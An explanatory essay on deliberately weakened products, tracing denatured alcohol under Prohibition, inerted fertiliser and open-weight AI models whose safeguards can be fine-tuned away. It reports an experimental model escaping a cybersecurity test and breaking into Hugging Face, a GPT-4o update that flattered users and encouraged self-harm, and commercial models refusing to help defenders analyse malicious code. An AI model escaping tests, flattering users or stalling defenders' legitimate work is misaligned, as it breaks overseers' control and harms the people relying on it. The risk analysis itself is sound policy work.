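# Deliberately weakened products, from denatured alcohol to open-weight AI models, and how well their limits hold

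## How a weakened product is meant to work

A weakened product is one that its maker has altered to make a harmful use hard while preserving the lawful use. Denatured alcohol is the standard example. A distiller makes ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, unfit to drink by adding a substance called a denaturant. Some denaturants are bitter, and others, such as methanol, are poisonous. Factories and households can then buy the ethanol as a solvent or fuel, free of the tax on liquor. Manufacturers have tried the same approach with fertiliser that bomb-makers could use as an explosive, and with cold tablets that drug producers could turn into methamphetamine. The most recent cases are open-weight AI models, whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and change. Some developers remove dangerous knowledge from these models before release, or keep it out of the training data.

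Reversal means restoring the use that the maker removed. It is rarely impossible, so most debate about weakened products is about how much money and effort reversal takes and who has a reason to attempt it.

### Altering the product or checking the buyer

The usual alternative is to leave the product as it is and control who may have it, through permits, identity checks or limits on quantity. American alcohol rules use both approaches. The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), which collects federal taxes on alcohol, approves five formulas for completely denatured alcohol, and customers need no permit to buy it, according to TTB's *Completely Denatured Alcohol*. Specially denatured alcohol has separate formulas, and anyone who procures, uses, recovers or deals in it needs a TTB permit. In completely denatured alcohol, the denaturant replaces the check on the buyer, though only registered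 distilleries may make the product and federal law still requires a permit to recover the spirit.

A permit requirement screens buyers at the point of sale, but it does little to stop theft, customers who lie, or resale to friends. An alteration stays with the product wherever it goes, but it affects every buyer, honest or not, and a person who wants to reverse it can work in private for as long as their money lasts.

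AI developers face the same choice. A company that keeps its model private and sells access over the internet can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can do this centrally for an open-weight model. Developers can supply filtering software with the model, but users can run the model without it, so any lasting protection has to be in the model itself.

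### Four things to measure

Reversal cost is the money, time and skill a person needs to restore the removed use, plus any material lost in the process. It differs between a chemist with a laboratory and a teenager in a kitchen, even for the same bottle, so a published figure means little without a note of who did the work.

The price and availability of substitutes matter as much. Instead of reversing the weakening, a person may turn to another source of the same harmful use, such as smuggled liquor in place of denatured alcohol, or a library or a rival model without the limit in place of a weakened AI model. Writers on AI policy discuss this as "marginal risk", which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as the amount by which a release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Hall (2026), in *China’s open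 AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who argues that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable ones from malicious actors elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues identify a weakness in this kind of argument. Several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together increase it greatly, because each release becomes one of the substitutes against which people judge the next.

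Weakening a product also burdens lawful users, who may pay more, get worse performance or lose some uses. Hall describes how, in the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts downloadable AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Developers still controlled the models that refused, but weakening a model by altering its weights can burden defenders in the same way, because they need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Lawful users have substitutes too, so a maker that weakens its product too much may lose them to a competitor that does not.

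The remaining measure is harm to people who use the product despite the limit. Some people drink denatured alcohol without removing the denaturant, and if it is poisonous, it injures them, as it did many drinkers during Prohibition, the American ban on liquor from 1920 to 1933. Counting the misuse prevented but not these injuries overstates what the limit achieved.

### When reversal pays

A simple condition connects the first two measures. Let P be the price of the weakened product, R the reversal cost and S the price of the best substitute, all for the same usable quantity. Reversal pays when

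P + R < S.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a litre of denatured alcohol costs $2, a litre of comparable drinkable spirit costs $20, and making the denatured litre drinkable costs $8 in labour, equipment and lost alcohol. The total is $10, so a buyer saves $10 a litre by reversing the denaturing. If a new denaturant raises the reversal cost to $25, the total becomes $27 and it is cheaper to buy the spirit from a liquor shop. Even with the old denaturant, reversal would save nothing if a bootlegger sold comparable spirit for $9 a litre.

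The limit deters reversal as long as reversal costs more than the difference in price between the full-strength product and the weakened one. The maker can influence the cost of reversal through the choice of denaturant but has little control over the full-strength product's price. Lawful users want the weakened product to be cheap, but each dollar off its price lets someone spend a dollar more on reversal and still save money. With alcohol, the state creates part of the price gap by taxing the drink and exempting the solvent.

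This reasoning assumes that people know their options and compare costs. Someone who can find no substitute at any price may accept a very high reversal cost, and the comparison doesn't apply to someone who drinks the denatured product as it is. Because R varies between people, a better denaturant usually makes reversal unprofitable for some people but not others, so a limit can be worth having even though a skilled person can defeat it.

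### Goods that people can copy

The example assumes that each litre must be treated separately to undo the weakening. Alcohol, fertiliser and tablets all work this way. Someone who has treated a thousand litres may have become quicker at it, but the next litre still takes labour and material, and the supply runs out as people use it.

An AI model is a file or a set of files, so once one person has reversed its limit, others can copy the result at almost no cost. If the reversal costs F and n people use the result, each user's share is F/n. Suppose, to invent another number, that the first reversal costs $100,000. Each user's share is then $100,000 if there is one user, $100 if there are a thousand and ten cents if there are a million. When the download is free, as it often is, P is zero too and the condition becomes F/n < S. With enough users, this holds for almost any value of S, so it hardly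 matters how hard the average person would find the reversal. What matters is how much it would cost the most capable person who is willing to share the result.

People share altered copies of open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person's malicious fine-tuning is enough to supply many others, because the altered version can be passed on. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

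Each user still faces some cost, though, because running a model takes hardware. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse sits mainly with well-resourced actors. Lawful users pay for hardware too, so this is not strictly a reversal cost, but it limits how many people can use a model that someone else has restored. People also need a reason to share a restored model. Many users find refusals annoying, so a model without them has a ready audience, but a group that had spent heavily to restore knowledge about weapons would have less reason to publish the result. If nobody publishes such a model, each group that wants one has to bear the full F.

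### Weights, training and release

A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece. It consists of a very large number of connected nodes, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Whatever the model has learned is held in the weights together, not in a separate list of facts from which a developer could delete the dangerous ones.

Training sets the weights. A training program measures the model's errors on example text and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Each adjustment is called a step. Token counts measure how much text the model has processed. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

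Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of varied text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example to improve its legal drafting or its command of a minority language. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model.

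This difference in scale explains why fine-tuning is the main threat to a limit inside the weights. A model's tamper resistance is how much its weights can change before the limit fails, and researchers usually measure it in steps or tokens of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that it is unclear how much the need to obtain suitable training data would hold anyone back. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work difficult enough.

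Developers cannot simply rule out fine-tuning, because it is much of what lawful users want from open weights. The benefits of release, according to Tse and colleagues, include adapting a model to neglected languages and specialised professional work, and running it on the user's own premises when the data are sensitive. A factory that uses denatured alcohol as a solvent has no reason to remove the denaturant, but a hospital that adapts a model to its medical notes uses the same technique as someone who wants to remove the model's limits. Even fine-tuning on commonly used, harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards.

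A developer also cannot recall weights after release, because every download is a complete working copy that no longer depends on the developer. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI products. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's own servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but motivated ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A distiller cannot recall a sold bottle either, but can change the formula for the next batch while customers use up the old stock. Old copies of a model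 do not get used up, and they lose their value only as better models appear.

### Refusing, forgetting and never having learned

A model that refuses certain requests still has the dangerous knowledge it learned in pretraining. Its developer fine-tuned it to decline those requests, so someone who wants the knowledge only has to undo the refusals. Denatured alcohol is similar because it still contains all of its ethanol.

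Unlearning is a change to a trained model that aims to stop it from showing chosen knowledge at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, unlearning can make a model substantially safer, but some good uses of the same knowledge are lost. Casper and colleagues observe that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, and that methods which start after pretraining may face fundamental limits. It is also hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only hard to reach. If a small amount of fine-tuning brings the answers back, the knowledge was probably there all along. Researchers call this recovery, and they often test for it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test that is an imperfect stand-in for knowledge relevant to weapons.

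Some researchers have proposed training a model to hold specific false beliefs about hazardous procedures, instead of keeping it ignorant of them. This is the closest AI counterpart to a poisonous denaturant, because it misinforms any user who trusts the answer, who could be a student or a safety officer. Casper and colleagues also object on practical grounds that the false beliefs do not carry over reliably to related questions, and that changing one belief can disturb others.

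Data filtering produces a model that never learned the material, because the developer removes chosen documents before training begins. Reversing this means teaching the model the subject from scratch, which requires the documents as well as computing time. This should make filtering the hardest of these limits to reverse. Filtering is also awkward for the developer, who must decide what to leave out before a long and costly training run and may discover a mistake only at the end.

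A model whose weights lack a piece of knowledge can still answer questions about a textbook or scientific paper that the user supplies. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using such documents, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model without the knowledge would be a worse research assistant than one with it. The researchers know of no direct test of this in large models.

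## Industrial alcohol made undrinkable

Governments began denaturing alcohol to protect their heavy taxes on spirits. These taxes made ethanol too expensive for uses such as making paint or fuelling lamps, but if governments had exempted plain ethanol sold to industry, people would have bought it to drink. European countries had long used denaturing by the time the U.S. Congress passed *An Act For the withdrawal from bond, tax free, of domestic alcohol* in June 1906. From January 1907, distillers could supply alcohol free of federal tax for industry, fuel, light and power, provided they mixed it with methanol (wood alcohol) or another substance that made it unfit to drink.

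Besides the denaturant, the Act required a government officer to supervise the mixing. Anyone who supplied, handled or used the alcohol had to keep books that revenue officers could inspect at any time. Recovering drinkable alcohol from the mixture carried a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and offenders also forfeited their business property and premises. Factories could collect alcohol that evaporated during manufacturing, but only to reuse it in manufacturing. Congress set aside $250,000 for chemists, inspectors and equipment.

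Farmers had expected the law to bring them cheap tax-free alcohol, but it did not, according to the U.S. Senate Finance Committee's *Manufacture of Denatured Alcohol by Mixing Domestic and Wood Alcohol*. Even after Congress dropped some of the more burdensome rules in March 1907, a distilling plant cost too much and took too much skill to run.

### From tax device to enforcement tool

National Prohibition began in January 1920. It outlawed making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, though not drinking them, and it let factories use ethanol, which many large businesses needed. Before 1920, anyone put off by denatured alcohol could buy taxed whiskey instead. Under Prohibition, the only legal sources of drink were medical and religious supplies and limited home production, so denaturing, which was designed to prevent tax evasion, now had to keep people from drinking.

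Prohibition also made it more profitable to reverse denaturing, because it raised the price of other alcoholic drinks. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) cites estimates that alcoholic drinks cost at least five times as much under the ban. Industrial alcohol stayed cheap. *Use of Alcohol from Farm Products in Motor Fuel* (Bureau of Agricultural Economics, 1933) puts the cost of making alcohol from corn at 27 to 52 cents a gallon, with about 9 cents more for denaturing, distribution and profit. Time's *No Beverage* reports that a rough drink called "smoke" sold for 5 or 10 cents a glass on the Manhattan waterfront in 1928. A gallon fills about forty three-ounce glasses, so even this drink brought in $2 to $4 a gallon. The production costs date from the Depression, when grain was unusually cheap, but the gap was wide enough to pay for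 considerable chemical work to remove the denaturants.

Criminal syndicates hired chemists to make the alcohol drinkable. The science journalist Deborah Blum reported in Slate in 2010 that they paid their chemists far more than the government paid its own, and that stolen industrial alcohol became the country's main source of liquor. Syndicates could save money by leaving some of the poison in, which put drinkers at risk. The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019) reports that 98 per cent of the 480,000 gallons of bootleg liquor seized in New York in 1926 contained poisonous additives, although bootleggers usually reduced the danger by diluting their liquor heavily.

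The Treasury was slow to see how capable the chemists had become. Lincoln Andrews, the Assistant Secretary in charge of Prohibition, testified in April 1926 that until about two months earlier, everyone had believed shops could sell alcohol-based antifreeze "as freely as water" because nobody could make it drinkable (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, *The National Prohibition Law*, 1926). Then agents found one plant making drinking alcohol from antifreeze and another, in the same city, making it from embalming fluid. Andrews said the department did not expect people to drink something sold to keep an engine from freezing. Senator James Reed of Missouri replied that people who want a drink often defy expectations.

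### How much alcohol leaked

Much of the leakage began with the permit system. Distilleries had done their own denaturing before Prohibition, but about thirty independent denaturing plants had opened since. Andrews saw no economic need for them and thought they were simply bootlegging organisations. Bootleggers also set up firms with a lawful use for alcohol, such as making perfume or tobacco spray, and sold most of their supply to the illegal trade. They sold some perfume at low prices to look genuine, which hurt honest competitors. A stronger denaturant could not prevent the sale of alcohol diverted before it was added. The Treasury had refused to renew 340 permits, but the day before Andrews described the problem to the senators, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law did not provide for annual review.

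Estimates of how much industrial alcohol was stolen vary widely. According to Slate, the Treasury believed that bootleggers were stealing about 60 million gallons (230 million litres) a year by the mid-1920s. James Doran, the Commissioner of Prohibition, estimated in a statement for *Prohibition Still at Its Worst* (Fisher and Brougham, 1928) that about 13 million of the 105 million gallons produced in the year to June 1926 had been diverted.

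The Treasury figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that bootleggers were taking more than half of the country's industrial alcohol. But Doran's figure looks low compared with the local evidence. Chester Mills, who had run federal enforcement in New York, estimated that plants in and around the city had been supplying bootleggers with about ten million gallons a year. In the Philadelphia district, closer supervision cut the denaturing plants' output from 1.7 million gallons in January 1926 to 500,000 in February. If all the missing alcohol had been going to bootleggers, that district alone was supplying them at a rate of more than 14 million gallons a year. Different units may explain part of the disagreement, because a gallon of nearly pure alcohol makes about two gallons of spirits. The true figure was probably between the Treasury's and Doran's.

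### The stronger formulas

In 1926 and 1927, the Treasury reduced the formulas for completely denatured alcohol from six to two, strengthened both, and removed doubtful firms from its list of permit holders. It also made the alcohol more poisonous, hoping to raise bootleggers' costs and frighten their customers. Rothman (2015), in *The History of Poisoned Alcohol Includes an Unlikely Culprit*, cites a January 1927 report in Time magazine about a new formula that was twice as poisonous. It contained four parts of methanol to a hundred of ethanol, and three ordinary drinks of it could cause blindness. Slate gives a higher maximum of 10 per cent methanol and lists other poisons in that year's formulas, including benzene and mercury salts.

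Diversion fell. Doran said in July 1928 that agents were seizing very little denatured alcohol compared with one or two years earlier. For the year to June 1930, the Director of Prohibition estimated diversion at 9 million proof gallons, and a statistician put it at 15 million. A proof gallon is half alcohol, so these figures equal roughly 5 and 8 million gallons of industrial spirit.

The poison deserves at most part of the credit. Permit checks improved over the same period, and from 1928 the government limited production to what it thought industry needed. New methods and cheaper raw materials also let bootleggers distil their own liquor in large plants. The authorities had seized 2,375 stills in 1913, and by 1929 federal and state agents together were seizing more than twelve times as many. As this liquor became cheap and plentiful, bootleggers had less reason to pay a chemist to treat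 industrial alcohol, whatever the Treasury put in it.

### The deaths in New York

Over Christmas 1926, people poisoned by liquor filled the wards of Bellevue Hospital in New York. Slate reports that more than 60 people were desperately ill and eight had died by the evening of Christmas Day, and that another 23 died in the city over the next two days, for a total of 31. Ravenna (2025), in *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway*, gives the total as 23. A news agency report of 27 December, reproduced in Blanchard's *1926* (2025), lists 11 deaths and 73 people treated in hospital. Its death count may be lower because it was written before the last victims had died. Later writers seem to disagree about whether the 23 deaths include the first eight.

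These Christmas deaths came before the more poisonous formulas, although Slate presents them as the formulas' first result. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017) lists among its sources a Chicago Tribune story of 30 December 1926, whose headline announced a double ration of poison from 1 January. Methanol had been a standard denaturant since 1906, so industrial alcohol made under the older rules could have killed the victims, as could wood alcohol sold directly as drink.

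Annual figures are just as hard to interpret. Slate reports 400 deaths from poisonous alcohol in New York in 1926 and 700 in 1927. Records kept by Charles Norris, the city's chief medical examiner, show 741 deaths from alcoholism in 1926, compared with 621 in 1910, when liquor was legal. Deaths from "alcoholism" include people killed by ethanol itself, so the two counts for 1926 probably measure different things. Early in Prohibition, few death certificates listed wood alcohol as the cause. Press Association's *Prohibition in America* reported Census Bureau figures of 10 such deaths in New York in 1910 and 14 in 1922.

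Supporters of Prohibition used evidence of this kind to argue that poisoned liquor was largely a myth. They cited a Connecticut laboratory's finding that the only important poison in bootleg liquor was alcohol, and noted that deaths had risen fastest in states without their own enforcement laws, such as New York and Maryland. The Metropolitan Life Insurance Company blamed more toxic liquor. Among its industrial policyholders, mostly wage-earners, the death rate from alcoholism and acute alcoholic poisoning was more than three times as high in 1926 as in 1920, and the company did not think people were drinking more spirits than during or before the war. It also thought death certificates understated the problem. Fisher and Brougham print both arguments, but neither side had the autopsies that could have settled the matter.

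### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Many accounts say the government's poison killed 10,000 people. Snopes traced the figure to Blum's article in Slate, which attributes it to "some estimates" without naming any. The Saturday Evening Post found it in an older book, Edward Behr's *Prohibition*, and noted that nobody seems to know how anyone arrived at it. The number has grown in retelling. Ravenna's article gives "more than 10,000" deaths in the text and "tens of thousands" in a photograph caption.

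Jacks and colleagues found earlier estimates ranging from 1,600 to 11,700 deaths a year from poisoned alcohol, and judged them imprecise and unclear in their methods. They made their own estimate from what happened after 1933, when some cities allowed alcohol sales again and others stayed dry. In cities that lifted the ban, deaths from accidents other than car accidents fell by 11.6 per cent. That category includes accidental poisoning, and the researchers calculate that repeal meant 3,277 fewer such deaths a year in American cities. At that rate it would take only about three years to reach 10,000. (They add that repeal was probably still bad for public health overall, because infant deaths rose by more.)

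Their estimate makes it likely that bad liquor of all kinds killed thousands of people, perhaps well over 10,000, but it doesn't show how many of them died from substances the Treasury had ordered into industrial alcohol. Illicit stills also produced contaminated spirits, and some sellers passed off pure wood alcohol as liquor. In October 1928, 33 people died in Manhattan in three days, mostly, according to Time, because vendors had suddenly begun selling wood alcohol instead of ordinary alcohol. Ten thousand is a reasonable guess at the total number of poisoning deaths, but nobody has shown that government denaturants caused that many.

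Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine sold in the same period, could contain up to 95 per cent alcohol, and the government required a high content of bitter ginger extract to discourage people from drinking it. Ravenna reports that manufacturers got round the rule by using an industrial chemical that turned out to damage the nerves. It affected an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 people, many of whom were left paralysed or with a distinctive limp.

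### Wheeler, Norris and Congress

The Treasury was open about the poison in industrial alcohol, and the public dispute was mainly about who was to blame when people drank it. Wayne Wheeler, counsel to the Anti-Saloon League, the lobby that had led the campaign for Prohibition, argued that the government had no duty to supply drinkable alcohol when the Constitution banned it. He called anyone who drank industrial alcohol "a deliberate suicide" and said that ending a bad habit would take years and that many people would die in the process. The League added that legal liquor had killed far more people before the ban. Some newspapers were no more sympathetic, and the Omaha Bee asked, "Must Uncle Sam guarantee safety first for souses?"

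Wheeler's argument is strongest if drinkers knew what they were drinking. The Prohibition unit's chief chemist claimed that nobody could taste denatured alcohol without realising it was unfit to drink. But according to The Saturday Evening Post, the same official had admitted in 1923 that only a skilled chemist in a well-equipped laboratory could detect wood alcohol. The magazine also reports that the League lobbied to have the word "poison" removed from the containers. Newspaper readers knew that bootleg liquor could be dangerous, but a customer in a speakeasy could not tell whether a particular drink was dangerous.

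At a press conference after the Christmas deaths, Norris said the government knew that poison was not stopping people from drinking, so it was morally responsible for the deaths even if it could not be held legally responsible. His office tested confiscated whiskey, publicised deaths from poisoned alcohol and warned in 1928 that practically all the liquor on sale in New York was toxic. Norris also objected that the policy fell hardest on the poor, because the rich could afford the best whiskey available while most of the people dying bought what he called "low grade stuff".

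Several members of Congress agreed with him. Senator Edward Edwards of New Jersey called the policy "legalized murder", and Reed said only someone with "the instincts of a wild beast" would want to kill or blind a person for taking a drink. Time's *The Senate* reports that the Senate adopted Edwards's resolution asking Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon to reveal what part the Anti-Saloon League had played in choosing the poisons.

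Seymour Lowman, who succeeded Andrews at the Treasury, made the policy harder to defend in 1927. He said that poisoned liquor was quickly killing off drinkers on the fringes of society, and called this "a good job" if it left the country sober. In 1928 a federal grand jury cleared the government of responsibility for a wood-alcohol death, reasoning that wood alcohol was a recognised poison and not a drink. Snopes concludes that the government added lethal chemicals to industrial alcohol but did not set out to kill people. Blum largely agrees but is much harsher about what followed, telling Ravenna that officials came to know they were killing people and did not stop.

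### Denatured alcohol today

When Prohibition ended in December 1933, drinkers could buy legal liquor again and denaturing went back to protecting a tax, but the government still had to prevent fraud. Monte Lemann, a member of the federal commission that reviewed Prohibition in 1931, had written in a separate report, reproduced by the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, that even without the ban the government would have to supervise industrial alcohol plants and prevent diversion to protect its revenue. American law still requires a permit to recover the spirit.

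Denatured alcohol has no technical advantage over plain ethanol, and people buy it because it is cheaper. A denaturant must make the alcohol unpleasant enough to deter people from drinking it, be hard to remove, and leave the alcohol fit for the buyer's purpose. No single additive suits every industry, so manufacturers have used hundreds. Some lawful users, such as food producers and laboratories doing some work with DNA, still need pure ethanol.

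European rules have moved away from methanol. British regulations of 2005 required 9.5 parts of wood naphtha, essentially methanol, to 90 parts of alcohol, along with a foul-smelling chemical and a violet dye that made the product easy to recognise. In 2013 the European Union agreed on a common formula, which member states recognise when they exempt denatured alcohol from duty. It contains two industrial solvents and a very small amount of intensely bitter denatonium, but no methanol. New Zealand has also removed methanol from its approved formula for methylated spirits.

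The main argument against methanol is that some people will drink denatured alcohol whatever is in it, and methanol can blind or kill them with little warning. Drinking denatured alcohol was so common in the Soviet Union, especially during the government's anti-drinking campaigns, that "denaturat" appears in songs and novels. Alcohol that contains denatonium and solvents instead of methanol is still unsafe to drink, but it tastes obviously bitter from the first mouthful.

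### Why the limit works for a tax

Ordinary buyers have little to gain from reversing the denaturing, mainly because they use so little alcohol. As an invented example, suppose a syndicate spends $100,000 a year on equipment, chemists and bribes, plus 50 cents on each gallon it treats. If it treats a million gallons a year, reversal costs it 60 cents a gallon. A household that spends $500 on equipment and treats ten gallons pays $50.50 a gallon, even if it also spends only 50 cents treating each one. It would also risk prosecution to avoid the tax on ten gallons of spirits that it could buy safely from a shop.

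Large-scale fraud is still possible, but legal competition makes it less profitable. During Prohibition, a syndicate's customers had no legal alternative except a doctor's prescription or what they made at home. Today a syndicate would have to undercut legal liquor of known quality by enough that customers would risk poisoning, and the tax on legal liquor limits how large a discount it can offer. Very high taxes can bring the illegal trade back. In early 2010 Slate reported 16 recent deaths in Indonesia from bootleg alcohol, which sellers there make to avoid steep taxes. They brew their own, however, instead of treating industrial spirit.

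Denaturing also does not have to work perfectly to protect a tax, because an authority that loses a few gallons in every hundred to fraud still collects the duty on the rest. Prohibition, by contrast, was supposed to stop the country drinking, so each gallon that reached a speakeasy was a failure of the law.

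## Fertiliser made hard to explode

A limit on fertiliser must be much more reliable than one that protects a liquor tax, because bomb-makers need only a tiny fraction of what farmers use. Ammonium nitrate is a popular fertiliser because it supplies nitrogen, which most farmland lacks. It is also a strong oxidiser, so it readily gives up oxygen and can make a fuel burn extremely fast. Mining companies use it to break rock, and in 1995 the ammonium nitrate they bought made up nearly two-thirds of the American explosives market.

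Ammonium nitrate is much harder to spoil selectively than alcohol. A denaturant can make alcohol unfit for drinkers while leaving it usable in factories, but farmers and bomb-makers both want ammonium nitrate itself. Governments have asked manufacturers to dilute it with inert material or to find an additive that stops it exploding. Dilution leaves less plant food in each sack. The U.S. Treasury could counter the bootleggers' chemists by adding more poison to alcohol, but if a fertiliser manufacturer keeps adding filler, farmers will stop buying the product.

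### Dilution in Northern Ireland

In the early 1970s, terrorists in Northern Ireland made bombs from stolen commercial explosives. When the authorities tightened control of these, the bombers turned to farm chemicals, including ammonium nitrate. From 1972, regulations allowed only diluted ammonium nitrate fertiliser to be sold there, according to the National Research Council's *Rendering Explosive Materials Inert* (1998). Most farmers ended up using calcium ammonium nitrate, or CAN, which contains a mineral filler.

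Bombers soon learned to use CAN as well, and set off several devastating bombs in Northern Ireland and London. The council judged that the rule had made bombs somewhat harder to build but had not prevented them. In the early 1980s the authorities formed a committee to look for a replacement fertiliser, but it had found nothing acceptable by the time the council wrote.

South Africa ended up with a similar product because its law treats the porous form of ammonium nitrate as an explosive. This makes the porous form too expensive for farmers, so they buy a diluted fertiliser that the law does not regulate. South African mines also use the diluted fertiliser as a blasting ingredient, which the council took as a sign that dilution does not always weaken an explosion much.

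### The 1998 study

In April 1995 a bomb made with ammonium nitrate destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Congress then ordered a study of whether manufacturers could mark explosive materials, make them inert, or sell them only under licence. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, appointed a committee to carry it out. The committee ranked common chemicals by how easily a bomber could obtain and use them, and put ammonium nitrate first.

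It then listed eight properties of an ideal inerting method. The method would prevent an explosion, resist attempts to undo it and keep working over time. The treated fertiliser would be no more dangerous to make or handle, would feed crops as well as before and would do negligible harm to the environment. The method would also add no cost for anyone and be acceptable to the public. Denatured alcohol is worth having even though it would fail several of these tests, so an inerting method could also be worth having if it fell well short of the ideal.

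But the committee could not find even an imperfect method it was willing to recommend. According to the study's summary, published by the National Academies, no known technique would greatly reduce the power of a large bomb without seriously harming the fertiliser. There was a way to defeat every earlier method. Congressional hearings after the Oklahoma City bombing had discussed a method patented in 1968, but later tests showed that the treated fertiliser could still explode. The inventor had not tested it under conditions like those in a large bomb. There was no standard test for such claims, and nobody had thoroughly studied how the proposed additives would affect crops or farmers' costs.

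The committee therefore advised against requiring bulk fertiliser to be made inert, and recommended more research. It preferred sales controls that would tighten as the threat grew. Shops selling bagged ammonium nitrate would have to either offer a mixture that could not explode or ask buyers for identification and keep records. If bombings increased, bulk buyers would have to show identification too. At the highest level of threat, sellers would need licences and buyers would need permits. The government would consider making bulk fertiliser inert only at that stage, and only if researchers had found a method that was effective, affordable and good for crops.

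### The Afghan ban

Bombers in Afghanistan later made CAN, which had disappointed in Northern Ireland, their main ingredient. President Hamid Karzai signed a decree on 21 January 2010 banning the import, production, transport, sale and use of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, according to State Department adviser Mary Beth Goodman's testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Jamming the IED Assembly Line* (2011). Another witness at the hearing dated an import ban to September 2009. Farmers had a month to hand in their stocks in exchange for urea, another nitrogen fertiliser. Mining and construction firms could still use ammonium nitrate with a permit, but by November 2010 the government had issued none.

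Almost all of the CAN came from Pakistan, where two factories made it legally for local farmers. Pakistan banned exports, but its fertiliser was cheap and Afghanistan was short of it, so smugglers hid sacks under other goods or repackaged the fertiliser as something harmless. The border is about 1,500 miles long, and officials inspected only a small percentage of the trucks at the two main crossings. Pentagon witnesses warned in 2010 that seizures would raise the black-market price and make smuggling more profitable.

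The clearest figures on the result come from *Combating Terrorism* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It reports that about 16,500 improvised bombs exploded or were found in 2011 in attacks on American forces in Afghanistan. About 80 per cent of improvised bombs there had a homemade explosive as the main charge, and more than 80 per cent of those explosives came from Pakistani CAN, so a weakened product supplied the main charge in nearly two-thirds of the bombs. ASIS International's *Left of the Boom* gives higher figures for ammonium nitrate, 83 per cent of bombs and 90 per cent of casualties, though the 83 per cent may refer only to bombs with homemade explosives.

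In December 2012 Lieutenant General Michael Barbero, head of the Pentagon's Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), testified that improvised bombs had killed or wounded 1,874 Americans that year, more than 60 per cent of American combat casualties. His statement, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Terrorist Networks in Pakistan and the Proliferation of IEDs* (2013), also shows how little the ban had achieved by itself. Bomb incidents rose from 9,300 in 2009 to 16,800 in 2011, then fell by 8 per cent in 2012. The United States sent many more troops to Afghanistan over this period, so there might have been even more bombs without the ban, but it clearly did not cut off the supply.

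GAO reported a Pentagon estimate that as little as 240 tons of CAN a year went into bombs in Afghanistan, or about one ton in every 4,000 that the two factories could make. Even if Pakistan had kept 99.9 per cent of the factories' full output from the bomb-makers, the rest would have been about four times what they used. Large seizures did not cut off the supply either. Coalition forces captured more than 341 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser in the year before Barbero testified, well above the 200 tons that he estimated had gone into bombs in 2012.

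### What reversal cost

Published prices suggest that fertiliser cost bomb-makers little. ASIS International reports that a $30 bag yielded enough material for six to eight bombs, or $4 to $5 a bomb. In August 2011 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn cited a JIEDDO expert's lower estimate of two to four bombs a sack, depending on the target, which would be $7.50 to $15 a bomb at the same price. A truck driver told reporters that he earned $20 for each crossing with sacks hidden in his load.

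These figures leave out labour, equipment and the bribes that smugglers paid, so they do not give the cost of converting the fertiliser separately. But the people who studied the bombs thought it was low. JIEDDO's *Fertilizers & Chemistry*, a 2012 paper for the International Fertilizer Association, told manufacturers that conversion was easy and inexpensive and that terrorists had several simple ways to defeat dilution. It also conceded that most proposed remedies were unfeasible, because the product still had to grow crops and nearly all of it went to legitimate users.

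Insurgents wanted bombs for their military effect, not for profit as bootleggers wanted alcohol, and a bomb that could destroy an armoured vehicle was worth far more to them than the few dollars of fertiliser inside it. A better filler that doubled or tripled the cost of removing it would probably have made no difference. To deter them, a manufacturer would have had to make removal so slow, conspicuous or unreliable that they gave up on the fertiliser altogether.

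### Pressure on the manufacturer

The Fatima Group of Lahore owned both factories, so American officials had only one company to persuade. They began talks with the Pakistani government and the manufacturer in early 2010, and by November the State Department was also working with private industry on less explosive versions of CAN. In 2011 Congress threatened to withhold $700 million in aid to Pakistan. Fatima's chairman, Arif Habib, told Hasan (2011), in *Fertiliser or bomb?*, that the company was changing the colour of its bags and granules to make them easier to trace and had stopped supplying dealers in Khyber-Pakhtunkhwa, one of the two provinces next to the main Afghan smuggling routes. He also said the Americans had not asked it to stop making CAN.

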